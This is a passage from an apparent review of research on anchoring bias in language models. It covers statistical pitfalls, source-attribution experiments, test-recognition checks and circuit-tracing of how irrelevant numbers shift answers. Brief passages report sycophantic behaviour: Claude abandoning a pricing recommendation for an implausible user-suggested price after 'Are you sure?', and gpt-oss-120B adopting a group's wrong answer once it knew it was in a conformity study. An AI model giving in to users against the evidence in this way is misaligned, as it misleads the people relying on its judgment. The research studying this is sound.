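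The t-test removes much of this noise from the counts of affected questions, because the paired differences for the model that alternates between 60 and 90 would usually average about zero. At the usual 5% significance level, chance should produce at most about two false positives in 40 questions. Llama-3.2-1B had 27 affected questions, which chance can't explain. Qwen3 had two, so its result is not evidence of an effect.

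But the rate of false alarms may have been higher than 5%. Removing extreme values makes answers look steadier than they are, so an ordinary t-test on the remaining answers finds too many differences. If the answers were normally distributed, the rate would be about 20%, or up to eight questions in 40. None of the four strongest models had more than eight affected questions. Chance could explain all of them only if the answers to nearly every question were also noisy enough to pass the 20% threshold, which is unlikely for models whose average change was 0.16 or less. Still, counts this low are weak evidence that an irrelevant number changes these models' answers.

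Two other problems remain even when a result is clearly significant. First, a result can meet the two conditions for different reasons. If the sentence raised the alternating model's average answer from 75 to 80, a t-test on 100 pairs would detect the difference. The question would then count as affected by more than 20%, although the real change was under 7% and the rest came from random variation.

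The other is that SynAnchors has no matched control and only one irrelevant number per question, so the added sentence itself may change the answers. Huang and colleagues' attempts to reduce anchoring also suggest this. Giving Llama-3.1-8B a relevant background fact raised the share of affected questions from 29.0% to 62.2%, and asking it to rethink its answer raised the share to 41.0%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same two changes raised it from 35.0% to 42.5% and 37.5%, respectively. It is more likely that the extra text itself changes the answers than that helpful facts make an irrelevant number more persuasive, especially since the facts could contain numbers too, such as the 27.8 million households in the UK. SynAnchors therefore shows that irrelevant sentences containing numbers change the answers of small models, but not that the answers move towards those numbers.

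### Movement towards the number

Owusu and colleagues measured which way the number shifted the model's answers. They took 100 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset, which collects estimates from anchoring studies on people, and gave each one a low and a high slot-machine number. In one question, the correct answer is 27 days and the machine stops on 15 or 49. The model chose among nine lettered options, and they calculated an *expected value*, the average of the options weighted by the probability the model gave each letter. Models can favor certain letters or positions, so they averaged over 20 random orders of the options. They compared each prompt with a matched control that had X's in place of the number, and divided the change in expected value by the range of the options.

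| Model | Shift after low number | Shift after high number | Questions that moved down after low number | Questions that moved up after high number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.035 | +0.042 | 98 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.063 | +0.023 | 92 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 | +0.134 | 98 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.141 | +0.202 | 75 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

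In all four models, low numbers lowered the expected value on average and high numbers raised it. For the question about 27 days, where the anchors are 34 days apart, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average shifts would lower the expected value by about five days and raise it by about seven. The controls kept the slot-machine sentence, so that sentence alone can't explain the shifts.

These figures convert roughly into anchoring indices. Because the options run from the low anchor to the high one, the sizes of the two shifts in each row add up to the gap between the anchored answers as a share of the gap between the anchors. This assumes that the two controls, which differ only in the number of X's, give about the same expected value. The index is about 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen figures are somewhat below the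 human range for standard anchoring. Even the Llama figures are about three times the largest effect that the phone replication could not rule out in people.

The comparison with people is loose because people gave a single estimate, whereas a model's expected value can shift while its most probable answer stays the same. The multiple-choice format may also make an effect more likely, because it lists the anchor as a possible answer. The slot-machine prompt also differs from the phone and restaurant studies, in which people judged something whose name included the number. Here the number appears in a separate sentence that has no obvious reason to be in the prompt.

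Owusu and colleagues also report how much probability moved between options, regardless of direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 15% of the probability moved after a low number and 16% after a high one, but the expected value fell by 6.3% of the range after low numbers and rose by only 2.3% after high ones. Much of the movement after high numbers must have been between neighboring options or in directions that canceled out.

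Valencia-Clavijo (2025) likewise examined a model's probabilities and found that anchors shift the whole distribution of possible answers, while controlling for the chance that a model had seen the questions in training. How far an anchor shifts a model's answer also depends on how certain the model is, which fits Bose's finding that anchors had no effect on familiar facts.

These studies offer no comparable evidence on the direction in which a number that is merely present in the prompt shifts large models' answers. Owusu and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the strongest models in SynAnchors date from 2024 and 2025. Jhang tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, but paired the irrelevant numbers with a comparison question.

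### An early test that found none

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, reported results that point in the opposite direction. They tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. Because they expected the model to know the answers to the usual anchoring questions, such as the number of countries in Africa, they instead asked it for the length of random strings of 40 to 60 symbols, which it could only estimate.

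The prompt was a few lines of computer code. In the first version, one line set a variable to a small number (10 to 29) or a large one (71 to 90), and the next line asked for the length of the string, which had nothing to do with the variable. The average estimate was 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones, a difference well within chance variation. In a second version with two such variables, the difference was significant, but estimates were lower after large numbers (39.9 on average) than after small ones (41.1).

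In the other two versions, the numbers were the true lengths of one or two other strings in the prompt. The reversal was larger. With one string, the estimates were 45.8 after a short one and 42.0 after a long one. With two, they were 48.9 after short strings and 46.3 after long ones. But these numbers were informative, because they showed the model what a string of a known length looks like, and the estimates also came closer to the true average of 50. A string of 50 characters is short next to one of 80, which may have lowered the estimates after long strings.

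The first two versions are the better test of incidental anchors. Their small and large numbers differ by 61 on average, yet the anchoring indices are about 0 and −0.02. Shaki and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 showed no anchoring, and mention that they could not reproduce an earlier study's positive result. Their finding doesn't directly contradict the later ones, since they used a different model and a different task. Code often contains variables that the next line doesn't use, whereas a slot machine rarely comes before a factual question. The string being judged was also in the prompt, so the model didn't depend on memory as it would for a fact. The experiment does show that a number in the prompt doesn't automatically shift every estimate that follows.

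### How much depends on the set-up

The effect can be very sensitive to the number of answer options. Owusu and colleagues repeated their test with two to nine options and measured the share of questions on which both anchors moved the answer in the expected direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 87% with two options and 85% with nine. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 2% with two options, 40% with five and 66% with nine.

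With two options, the Qwen model, which had the largest pull toward the anchors in the main experiment, moved strongly away from them. High numbers lowered its expected value by 0.421 of the range, and low numbers raised it by 0.105. Owusu and colleagues chose nine options partly because the direction of the effect was most consistent there, or nearly so. That was sensible for tracing an existing effect through the model's internal pathways, but it means that +0.202 comes from a format in which the effect shows up well and isn't an estimate of the pull in prompts generally.

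The number of options is one of many choices a researcher makes. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) systematically varied many of them. The experiment used nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families and five estimation questions. The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the question, gave the model a human-like persona, offered an incentive or was absent. The anchors came at three distances and were delivered in three ways, which Vaccaro calls comparative, embedded and incidental. The analysis either kept or removed outliers. Together, these choices make 9 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the experiment.

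The anchoring indices ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring by choosing among versions that all look defensible. Testing several models does not prevent this. A researcher could pick three models from different families that show consistent anchoring, even if most combinations from the larger set gave a different answer, and the agreement would look like a check on the result.

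A range this wide doesn't show that anchoring in models is mostly noise, and Vaccaro presents the experiment as an illustration rather than a test of whether the effect is real. The lowest and highest of 2,430 estimates would lie far apart even if every version had the same true effect, because some estimates would be far too high or too low by chance. The index is also less stable when the anchors are close, because the same random change in the answer is divided by a smaller distance.

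The three delivery methods could also account for much of the spread. A third of the versions (810) used incidental delivery. If models were like people, those versions would cluster near zero and the comparative ones would lie well above it. The paper plots all 2,430 versions in a single curve without separating them by delivery method. The curve could therefore be a mix of three fairly stable effects, one for each kind of anchor, or even a single kind of anchor could have effects that vary unpredictably from one prompt to the next.

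### Stray numbers in mathematics problems

An irrelevant number can also cause an error when a model includes it in a calculation. Suppose Mia picks 42 apples, five of which are smaller than the rest, and gives 12 away. How many does she have left? The answer is 30, but a model that also subtracts the five small apples will answer 25. It has used the irrelevant number as an *operand*, one of the quantities in the calculation. In anchoring, by contrast, an estimate shifts towards the number.

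The anchoring index is misleading for errors of this kind. If the problem mentions ten small apples instead of five, the wrong answer falls from 25 to 20. The number rises by five and the answer falls by five, so the index is −1, which looks like extreme reverse anchoring. If the model added the small apples instead, its answers would be 35 and 40 and the index would be +1, the same as if it had copied the anchor.

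The index can also miss the error. If the model subtracts the small apples in 30% of its answers and gets the rest right, the median answer is 30 in both versions of the problem, so the index is zero even though accuracy has fallen from 100% to 70%. For problems with a definite answer, comparing accuracy with and without the stray number is therefore better than using the index.

The pattern of wrong answers helps tell the two apart. Operand errors cluster on the few values that combining the numbers in the problem can produce, such as 25, while anchored estimates spread out between the model's usual answer and the anchor. If the model writes out its working, the extra subtraction will often appear in it.

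The distinction is harder to draw when a model calculates its estimate. One SynAnchors question is how many billion pieces of plastic packaging UK homes throw away each year, and a natural method is to multiply the number of households by the waste from each. If the model used a number from an unrelated sentence for either quantity, its answer could rise or fall by a large factor. Relative error would not distinguish that change from a pull towards the number.

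## Numbers the model is asked to consider or led to trust

Jhang tested newer models than those in the slot-machine studies, giving them the same numbers with different stated sources. When the prompt said a number came from a random generator, the answers of gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved, even though the models had to compare the number with the answer. When the prompt said the same number came from a reliable reference, their answers moved almost halfway towards it, although it was wrong.

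### The same number from two sources

Jhang's anchoring experiment used 50 questions with factual, numerical answers. The anchors were the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5, so a question whose answer is 600 would have anchors of 900 and 400. Each model received five versions of every question. One had no anchor. Two described the high or low anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. The last two attributed the same numbers to a "reliable reference source". Each version went to the model in a separate conversation, so no answer could affect another.

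Thirty of the questions come from SynAnchors. Jhang reviewed the 60 questions that Huang and colleagues had paired with a comparison and rejected 24 of them, 19 because they had no factual answer. Some of those 19 asked about preferences or bargaining. In SynAnchors, comparisons moved about a third of answers even in reasoning models, but a shift towards the anchor is harder to call an error when the question has no true answer. The test by Malberg and colleagues has a similar problem, since no fact determines what share of a budget a manager should allocate. It also records answers on an 11-point scale, so it detects a small effect only if the model chooses a different option as a result.

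The table gives the log anchoring index for direct answers, with 95% intervals. The last column shows the share of a separate set of screening questions that each model could already answer.

| Model | Random generator | Reliable reference | Answers known in screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) | 70% |
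| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning setting | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning setting | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) | 15% |

The high anchor is always 2.25 times the low one. An index of 0.49 therefore means that Sonnet's answers were typically about 49% higher after the high reference than after the low one. After the random numbers, the difference was about 1.5%.

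Source selectivity, the gap between the two indices, is about 0.47 for both Sonnet and gpt-6.1-sol. Jhang describes the comparison question only for the random-generator prompts. If the reference prompts lacked it, the two sets differ in more than the source, which could affect the gap. But a comparison usually strengthens an anchor's effect, at least in people, so this difference would make the measured gap too small.

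### What a small average can rule out

Flash at its low setting and gpt-oss-120b have the same average index for random numbers, 0.04, but the evidence behind the two figures is very different. Most questions went to each model only once per version, so the index for each of these questions depends on two answers. If one answer happens to be ten times the other, the question's index is 2.8 or −2.8, which shifts the average of 50 questions by 0.06. The width of Qwen3-8B's interval implies that its two answers differed by more than a factor of ten on some questions.

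Qwen3-8B's 0.95 is therefore poor evidence that it copies random numbers. The interval around that figure includes zero, and the model's index of −0.37 for the reliable reference, taken literally, would mean that its estimates move away from reliable sources. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index for the reliable reference was 0.60, with a much narrower interval, which suggests that the figures from single estimates are mostly noise.

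Another experiment in the same study suggests that the two noisiest models can distinguish an informed source from a random one. The models estimated the probability that one of two options was better for a person. Moving an adviser's recommendation from one option to the other changed that probability by about 50 points in gpt-oss-120b and 65 in Qwen3-8B. Moving a label that the prompt described as randomly assigned changed it by only one or two points.

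Jhang had planned formal tests of anchoring but dropped most of them before the main run. An anchor has little effect when a model can already answer the question correctly, so Jhang first gave each model ten screening questions without anchors, in both response formats. gpt-6.1-sol and both versions of Flash answered at least 80% correctly, so Jhang reported their anchoring results only descriptively. Jhang dropped several other tests because they had too little statistical power, and used Qwen3-8B only as a benchmark. The remaining tests measured whether random numbers pulled answers toward them on Sonnet (p = 0.32) and gpt-oss-120b (p = 0.44), and compared response formats on Sonnet. None of the three found a significant effect.

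As Jhang points out, a test that finds no significant effect doesn't show that the effect is negligible. To show that, a researcher has to decide in advance what range of effects is too small to matter, and the whole interval has to fall within that range. Jhang had set the smallest effect of interest at 0.10. Sonnet's interval, −0.066 to 0.097, falls just within −0.10 to 0.10, although Jhang did not plan this as a test. The interval for gpt-oss-120b is wide enough to include almost complete copying of the anchor, no effect, and an equally strong movement away from it. The anchor probably does pull Flash at its high setting, since that interval excludes zero, but by less than 0.10.

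Even the result for Sonnet mostly concerns questions that it can answer. Suppose it knew the answers to 70% of the 50 main questions, as in the screening, and random numbers had no effect on those. An average index of 0.019 would then mean an index of 0.06 on the remaining questions, and the upper limit of 0.097 would mean 0.32. These data would therefore be compatible with a moderate pull on the questions Sonnet was unsure about.

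Both models probably gave up some correct answers because the prompt called a wrong reference number reliable. If Sonnet had moved only on the 30% of questions it couldn't answer, its average index would have been at most 0.30, even if it had copied the reference every time. The observed index was 0.49. For gpt-6.1-sol, the maximum would have been 0.20, and the observed index was 0.43. Ten screening questions give only a rough idea of what a model knows, but these gaps are large.

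### How far an answer should move

Whether that was a mistake depends on how much weight the reference deserved. The formula for that weight comes from finding the most probable value, given the respondent's own estimate m (variance σ²) and the source's number a (variance τ²). With bell-curve uncertainties, this is the x that minimizes

(x − m)²/σ² + (x − a)²/τ².

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives

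x = (m/σ² + a/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²).

Each number counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The share that goes to the anchor is

weight on the anchor = prior variance / (prior variance + anchor variance) = σ² / (σ² + τ²).

Suppose a reference with a typical error of 20 gives the value 150, and two respondents each start from an estimate of 100. The first is quite sure, with a spread of 5, so the reference gets a weight of 25/(25 + 400), or 0.06, and the best answer is about 103. The second has a spread of 40, so the weight is 1,600/(1,600 + 400), or 0.8, and the best answer is 140. Both have used the same evidence correctly, so the size of the shift alone does not show whether a respondent is gullible. If the 150 came from a random generator, both should stay at 100, and any systematic shift would be an error.

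By this formula, an index of about 0.5 is right for a respondent who considers the source about as precise as their own knowledge. That assumption is reasonable for a reference work on an obscure subject, but harder to defend on a question the model answers correctly without help.

The formula also assumes that the source always gives a reading with a known error, so the number gets the same weight however far it is from the respondent's own estimate. Real sources sometimes give numbers unrelated to the right answer. Suppose a respondent estimates 100 with a spread of 5, and the source also has a typical error of 5 but has a 10% chance of being useless and giving any number from 0 to 1,000. If the source gives 110, the respondent can be more than 99% sure that it is working and should move halfway, to 105. If it gives 150, a working source is so unlikely to be that far off that this one is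 almost certainly useless, and the respondent should stay at 100 rather than move to 125, as the simpler formula would have it.

By this reasoning, a model that was sure of its answer had good reason to reject Jhang's references. Flash hardly moved on average at its high reasoning setting and moved about a fifth of the way at its low setting. This suggests that more reasoning may help a model reject a bad reference, although Jhang didn't set out to compare the two settings.

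A model may still be right to follow the reference, since developers often supply a document because its figures are more recent than the training data and they want the model to use them. A prompt that calls a source reliable can be read as an instruction to do so, and then the best index is 1. But an answer about halfway between the two numbers doesn't suit this reading either. If the model's own figure is 100 and the reference gives 150, an answer of 122 is wrong whichever of them is correct. Sonnet's average index of 0.49 could come from compromise answers like this, or from copying the reference on about half the questions and ignoring it on the rest. Copying half the time would be a problem of deciding when to trust a source, whereas compromise answers would look much more like anchoring in people.

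### Known facts and invented quantities

Bose varied the model's knowledge instead of the source, by asking gpt-oss-120B both general-knowledge questions from classic anchoring studies and matching questions about invented commodities. The system prompt either named the experiment or didn't, and it gave the model an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none. That makes six conditions for each kind of question, with 150 to 160 answers in each.

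On the familiar questions, the median anchoring index was 0.000 in all six conditions. On the invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. The formula gives these weights at its two extremes, which fits Bose's point that copying the anchor is arguably rational when it is the only information in the prompt.

This defense works only if the model has reason to take the number as a hint. A respondent who knows nothing about a commodity loses no accuracy by repeating a random number, but has no reason to prefer it to any other guess. Groups that saw high and low random numbers should therefore give similar answers. A test would be to ask about Bose's invented quantities with numbers from Jhang's random generator. If the index fell from about 1 to about 0, the model was treating the anchor as evidence. If it stayed near 1, the model copies whatever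 number is available.

Bose also concludes that the model lacks the partial reliance on anchors found in people, who know a little and have an index of around 0.49. But the experiment included only facts the model knew and quantities nobody could know, so it gave partial reliance little chance to appear. Bose acknowledges that distinguishing bias from rational use would require questions that the model knows to varying degrees. Jhang's questions come closer to this for the same model, which knew 40% of the screening answers, but the interval is too wide to show whether it relied partially on anchors.

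Medians also hide a minority of unusual answers. A median can be exactly zero even if the anchor moved a substantial share of the answers. On 3% to 4% of the invented items, the anchor was implausibly small and the model's estimate was many orders of magnitude larger. So even for a commodity that doesn't exist, the model's prior expectation of a reasonable value sometimes affected its estimate more than the anchor did.

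The absence of anchoring on familiar facts is consistent with Pagliaro's assessment of eight models, also from 2026, which Bose cites as finding weak anchoring on factual quantities. The near-total copying of anchors on invented quantities has less support, because Bose tested anchoring only on gpt-oss-120B.

### Experts, sellers and clients

In other experiments, the number comes from someone with knowledge or a motive. Lou and Sun, in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o hints attributed to an expert, compared them with factual and irrelevant hints, and found that biased hints influenced the models' answers. These models are now several generations old, but the result is still hard to interpret. Experts usually know more than the people who consult them, so a model would be justified in giving an expert's hint more than half the weight in its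 answer. Even a large shift towards the expert's number is therefore not a bias in itself. The irrelevant hints are a clearer test because they deserve no weight.

Jhang notes that the anchoring in Lou and Sun's study persisted when the prompt told the models to ignore the hint. In that case, any remaining shift is a failure to follow the instruction, even though the expert's number is as informative as before, because the user has asked for an answer that doesn't depend on it.

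In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate prices and told the sellers to use their opening price as an anchor. The researchers assessed the outcomes with one objective and one subjective measure. They found that anchoring influenced models much as it influences people, though reasoning models were less susceptible.

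A buyer can learn something from an opening price, because sellers whose goods cost more tend to ask for more. Sellers also exaggerate, so a sensible buyer discounts the figure without ignoring it. In the simulation, sellers used the tactic because the researchers had told them to, but a buyer had no way of knowing that. The agreed price may also be higher than the buyer's estimate of the item's value, because a buyer may pay more to save the deal. The tactic can cost money for anyone who lets a model negotiate for them, but the result doesn't establish that the buyers misjudged the value of what they were buying.

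The case for irrationality is stronger in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), where models recommended a selling price. After a single follow-up such as "Are you sure?", Claude often dropped its recommendation and adopted the price suggested to it, even an implausible one. ChatGPT revised its recommendations more cautiously. The question "Are you sure?" contains no information about the market, so it gives no reason to trust the suggested price more, and an implausible price is a reason to trust its source less. The behavior looks more like giving in to the user than misjudging evidence, and a standard anchoring test without a second turn would miss it.

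In *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, researchers asked each of five models for a price 20 times under each of two anchoring conditions. The index was 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. The other three models gave the same answer every time in both conditions. Twenty identical answers carry little more information than one, so this shows only that the anchors didn't change one particular answer, not that those three models resist anchors in general.

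AnchorBench, a benchmark that Borjigin and colleagues presented at the COLM conference in 2026, is meant to separate some of these cases. By Jhang's description, it distinguishes plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and introduces them into the prompt by several routes. But plausibility and relevance are different. Jhang's random numbers were irrelevant but plausible, because they were within a factor of 1.5 of the truth. A trusted source can also contain an absurd figure because of a misprint. To judge whether a model should have moved its answer toward a number, an experimenter has to vary the number's source separately from its size.

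### Whether models recognize the experiment

The training data of language models include accounts of the classic anchoring experiments and their results. A model that recognized such a test might imitate the human participants or correct for anchoring. In either case, its answers would be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

Bose tested this by telling the model, in half of the conditions, that it was taking part in a study of anchoring bias. On familiar questions the median index stayed at 0.000. On invented quantities, with no added personality, it rose from 0.95 to 1.01. Neither figure moved towards 0.49, as both would have if the model were imitating people, and the second did not fall, as it would have if the model were guarding against the bias.

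The same kind of label had a very large effect on gpt-oss-120B in another experiment. Bose repeated Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which a participant compares the lengths of lines after several other people have all given the same wrong answer. Without a label, the model never followed the group. When the prompt named the experiment, the model followed the group in 83% of the critical trials, and in some answers it stated the correct length before giving the group's answer. This suggests that the label's failure to change anchoring was not because the model ignores such labels.

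But Bose named the experiment and did not test whether familiar wording alone is enough for the model to recognize it. With the familiar questions, unlike the invented ones, the model knows the facts and the experiment is well known. Knowledge of the facts is probably the main reason for the contrast, since naming the experiment made so little difference.

Models can still respond differently when they recognize specific test material. Llama 3.3 70B, when given an agreeable personality and told which experiment it was in, followed the group in 46% of trials with Asch's lines but in only 4% when Bose replaced the lines with strings of symbols. This drop is consistent with the model recalling the famous study. Bose didn't run the anchoring questions on Llama models, so we can't tell from this study whether their anchoring also depends on famous wording.

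Valencia-Clavijo's *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) replaced the questions and anchor pairs that models might have memorized. Across six open models, the anchors still mostly shifted answers in the expected direction, though the strength of the effect varied widely. This makes it unlikely that models are only repeating published results when they show anchoring.

A model that has memorized a fact will resist the anchor even if the question is newly written, and Jhang's 20 new questions are about facts that can be looked up. Invented quantities avoid this problem, but they leave the model with nothing except the anchor to go on. Real quantities that are too obscure to have been memorized would let the model make an estimate without knowing the answer. An experimenter could find them by asking each question many times without an anchor and keeping the questions whose answers vary but stay within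 a sensible range.

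## How an irrelevant number acts inside the model

A model's answers to a question vary when it divides its probability among several candidates. Owusu and Feldman found that an irrelevant number moves more probability in these cases than when the model strongly favors one answer. Other researchers have traced how the number's influence travels through the network. But these studies don't yet show whether the model's estimate moves towards the number or whether the number just becomes a more likely answer because it appeared in the prompt.

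### Certainty and resistance

Owusu and Feldman drew 50 questions at random from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset. They tested a base, an instruction-tuned and a distilled model from each of the Llama and Qwen families, all with 7 or 8 billion weights. (Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, here DeepSeek-R1.) They summarized how the slot-machine sentence changed the probabilities of the nine candidate answers as the total variation distance:

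distance = ½ × sum over candidates of |probability with the anchor − probability without it|

Suppose a model gives the ages 78, 76 and 64 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 without the slot machine, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after the machine stops on 64. The changes are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.1. A tenth of the probability has moved from 78 to 64. The distance would be the same if that tenth had moved to 76 instead.

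The model's certainty in this example is 0.6, its highest probability before the anchor. Across the 600 distances in the study, an increase of one standard deviation in certainty went with a distance 0.037 smaller (p = 0.001). In an analysis that gave each model and each question its own baseline, the decrease was 0.052. Owusu and Feldman also measured how far each model's average estimate was from the truth. After they accounted for certainty, this error did not predict the distance (p = 0.48 and p = 0.74 in the two analyses). An anchor therefore seems to move a model's answers about as little when the model is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a partial exception, since its less accurate answers also shifted more. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman expanded the set to 99 questions.

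The relationship was steeper in the models with further training. The same increase in certainty was associated with a distance 0.084 smaller in the instruction-tuned models and 0.066 smaller in the distilled ones, but only 0.012 smaller in the base models, which could be due to chance. Yet certainty did predict resistance within each base model, though more weakly in Qwen than in Llama. Owusu and Feldman suggest that pooling the two base models hides the relationship because their confidence scales differ. If so, anyone using certainty to flag fragile answers would need a separate threshold for each model.

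Part of the relationship may be simple arithmetic. Suppose the slot machine triples the anchor's weight, and the model then rescales all the weights to sum to one. If the candidates start at 40%, 30% and 30%, and the anchor is one of the 30% candidates, it rises to 56% and the distance is 0.26. If they start at 90%, 5% and 5%, and the anchor is one of the 5% candidates, it rises to 14% and the distance is only 0.09. The result is the same whether or not the 90% candidate is correct. So certainty could predict resistance while accuracy does not, even if the number had the same influence inside the network every time.

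### High and low anchors

High anchors moved more probability than low ones in all six models. The difference in distance ranged from 0.023 to 0.128, was statistically significant in four models, and was largest when the model was moderately certain.

This doesn't establish that high numbers have a stronger effect, because the distance doesn't show direction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, high anchors raised the average estimate on 86% of questions, but low anchors lowered it on only 50%, the rate expected by chance. The control prompt was the question alone, so the slot-machine sentence may have raised this model's estimates regardless of the number in it, adding to the effect of high anchors and canceling some of the effect of low ones.

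The later study by Owusu and colleagues avoids this problem with matched controls. High anchors still moved more probability than low anchors did in all four of its models. The difference was very small in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose average estimate moved further after low anchors. The high and low anchors may also differ in their distance from the correct answer. In the question whose answer is 27 days, the low anchor is 12 days below it and the high anchor is 22 days above it.

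### What nine candidates leave out

The results also depend on which candidates are on the list. The Gandhi list includes 76, 77, 78 and 79 but nothing between 64 and 67, so the results can show a model's uncertainty between 77 and 78 but not between 65 and 66.

Rescaling also hides how likely the listed answers were originally. If a model gives all nine candidates a combined probability of 2%, and most of that goes to one of them, the model will look certain even though it would almost always have written something else. Owusu and Feldman acknowledge that results may differ for free answers. The list also always contains the anchor, so any tendency to repeat numbers from the prompt will count as anchoring.

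### Following the number through the layers

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer contains *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a *feed-forward block*, which processes each token separately. The values these parts compute for a token are its *activations*. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's activations for the prompt's last token.

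Huang and colleagues used *activation patching* to find out where the anchor matters. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and save all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise in the input for the tokens of interest, such as the slot-machine number and the subject of the question. The noise changes the probabilities of the answers.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved activation for one token in one layer.
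4. Measure how much closer this brings the probabilities to those of the first run.

If restoring an activation brings the original probabilities back, the model was relying on the information it held. Huang and colleagues measure the recovery as

recovery = D(original, noisy) − D(original, restored),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

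They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ten questions on which it had already shown anchoring. Six had a comparison question and four had only an irrelevant number. In the six comparison prompts, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered, but no more than the subject of the question, and the model's own answer to the comparison hardly mattered. In the other four, the irrelevant number had some influence, but less than the question's subject. In both sets, the anchor tokens had almost all of their influence in the earlier layers.

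Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, but the early peak may only show when the number's information moves to other tokens. Attention heads move information between tokens, so this information may reach the end of the prompt by the middle layers. After that, restoring the number's own activation would change little, even if the number still strongly affected the answer. The method also measures how much the answer depends on a token, but not whether the answer moves towards the number. The results cover only four irrelevant-number questions, all from one model, so the pattern could easily differ for other questions or models.

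### The connections that carry the effect

Owusu and colleagues looked for the pathways that carry the anchor's influence to the answer. To trace it, they needed a single quantity to follow. They chose the gap between two *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor's option

The anchors lowered m in all four models, so the anchor's option became more likely relative to the correct one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the odds of the anchor's option over the correct one typically rose by a factor of 1.1 after low anchors and 1.4 after high ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the factors were about 40 and 1,200. The fall in m was only loosely correlated with the shift in the average estimate (correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.75), so explaining m only partly explains that shift.

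The researchers then treated the network as a graph of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, connected by the paths along which one component's output reaches another. Testing every connection separately would take too long, so they estimated each one's importance by multiplying how much its signal differs between the anchored prompt and its control by how sensitive m is to that signal. The most reliable version of this estimate averages the sensitivity over a series of inputs between the two prompts.

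To check the ranking, they ran the control prompt, kept only the top-ranked connections as they were, and gave everything else the values from the anchored prompt. This selected set is a *circuit*, and its score is

faithfulness = (m with the circuit kept − m with nothing kept) / (m with everything kept − m with nothing kept)

Suppose m is 5 on the control prompt and 2 on the anchored one. If keeping a circuit at its control values gives an m of 4.4, its faithfulness is (4.4 − 2)/(5 − 2), or 0.8, which means that 80% of the drop caused by the anchor has been reversed. A value above 1 means that m has moved past its control value.

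Averaged over circuits of all sizes, scores were 0.92 to 0.97 for the best method of ranking connections and 0.60 to 0.71 for the equivalent method of ranking whole components. Selecting connections is more precise because a component can have many outgoing connections, only a few of which carry the anchor's influence. However, the averages overstate how well both methods work, because half of their weight falls on circuits that include more than half of the network. Even random sets of connections scored at least 0.25.

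Small circuits are a harder test. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits with 5% of the connections, a size at which random sets recover essentially nothing. The middle column uses the circuit the researchers found in the same model with the opposite anchor. The last column uses a circuit from the model's base or instruction-tuned counterpart.

| Model and anchor | Own circuit | Circuit from opposite anchor | Circuit from counterpart |
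|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

In the base models, the circuit from the opposite anchor recovers about as much as the model's own circuit for that anchor, or slightly more. Results vary more in the instruction-tuned models. For low anchors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit from the high anchor recovers twice as much as the model's own, so the rankings are only approximate at this size. Still, the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits share about two thirds of their connections, whereas two random sets of this size would share 5%.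 The model probably handles both kinds of anchor through much the same pathway.

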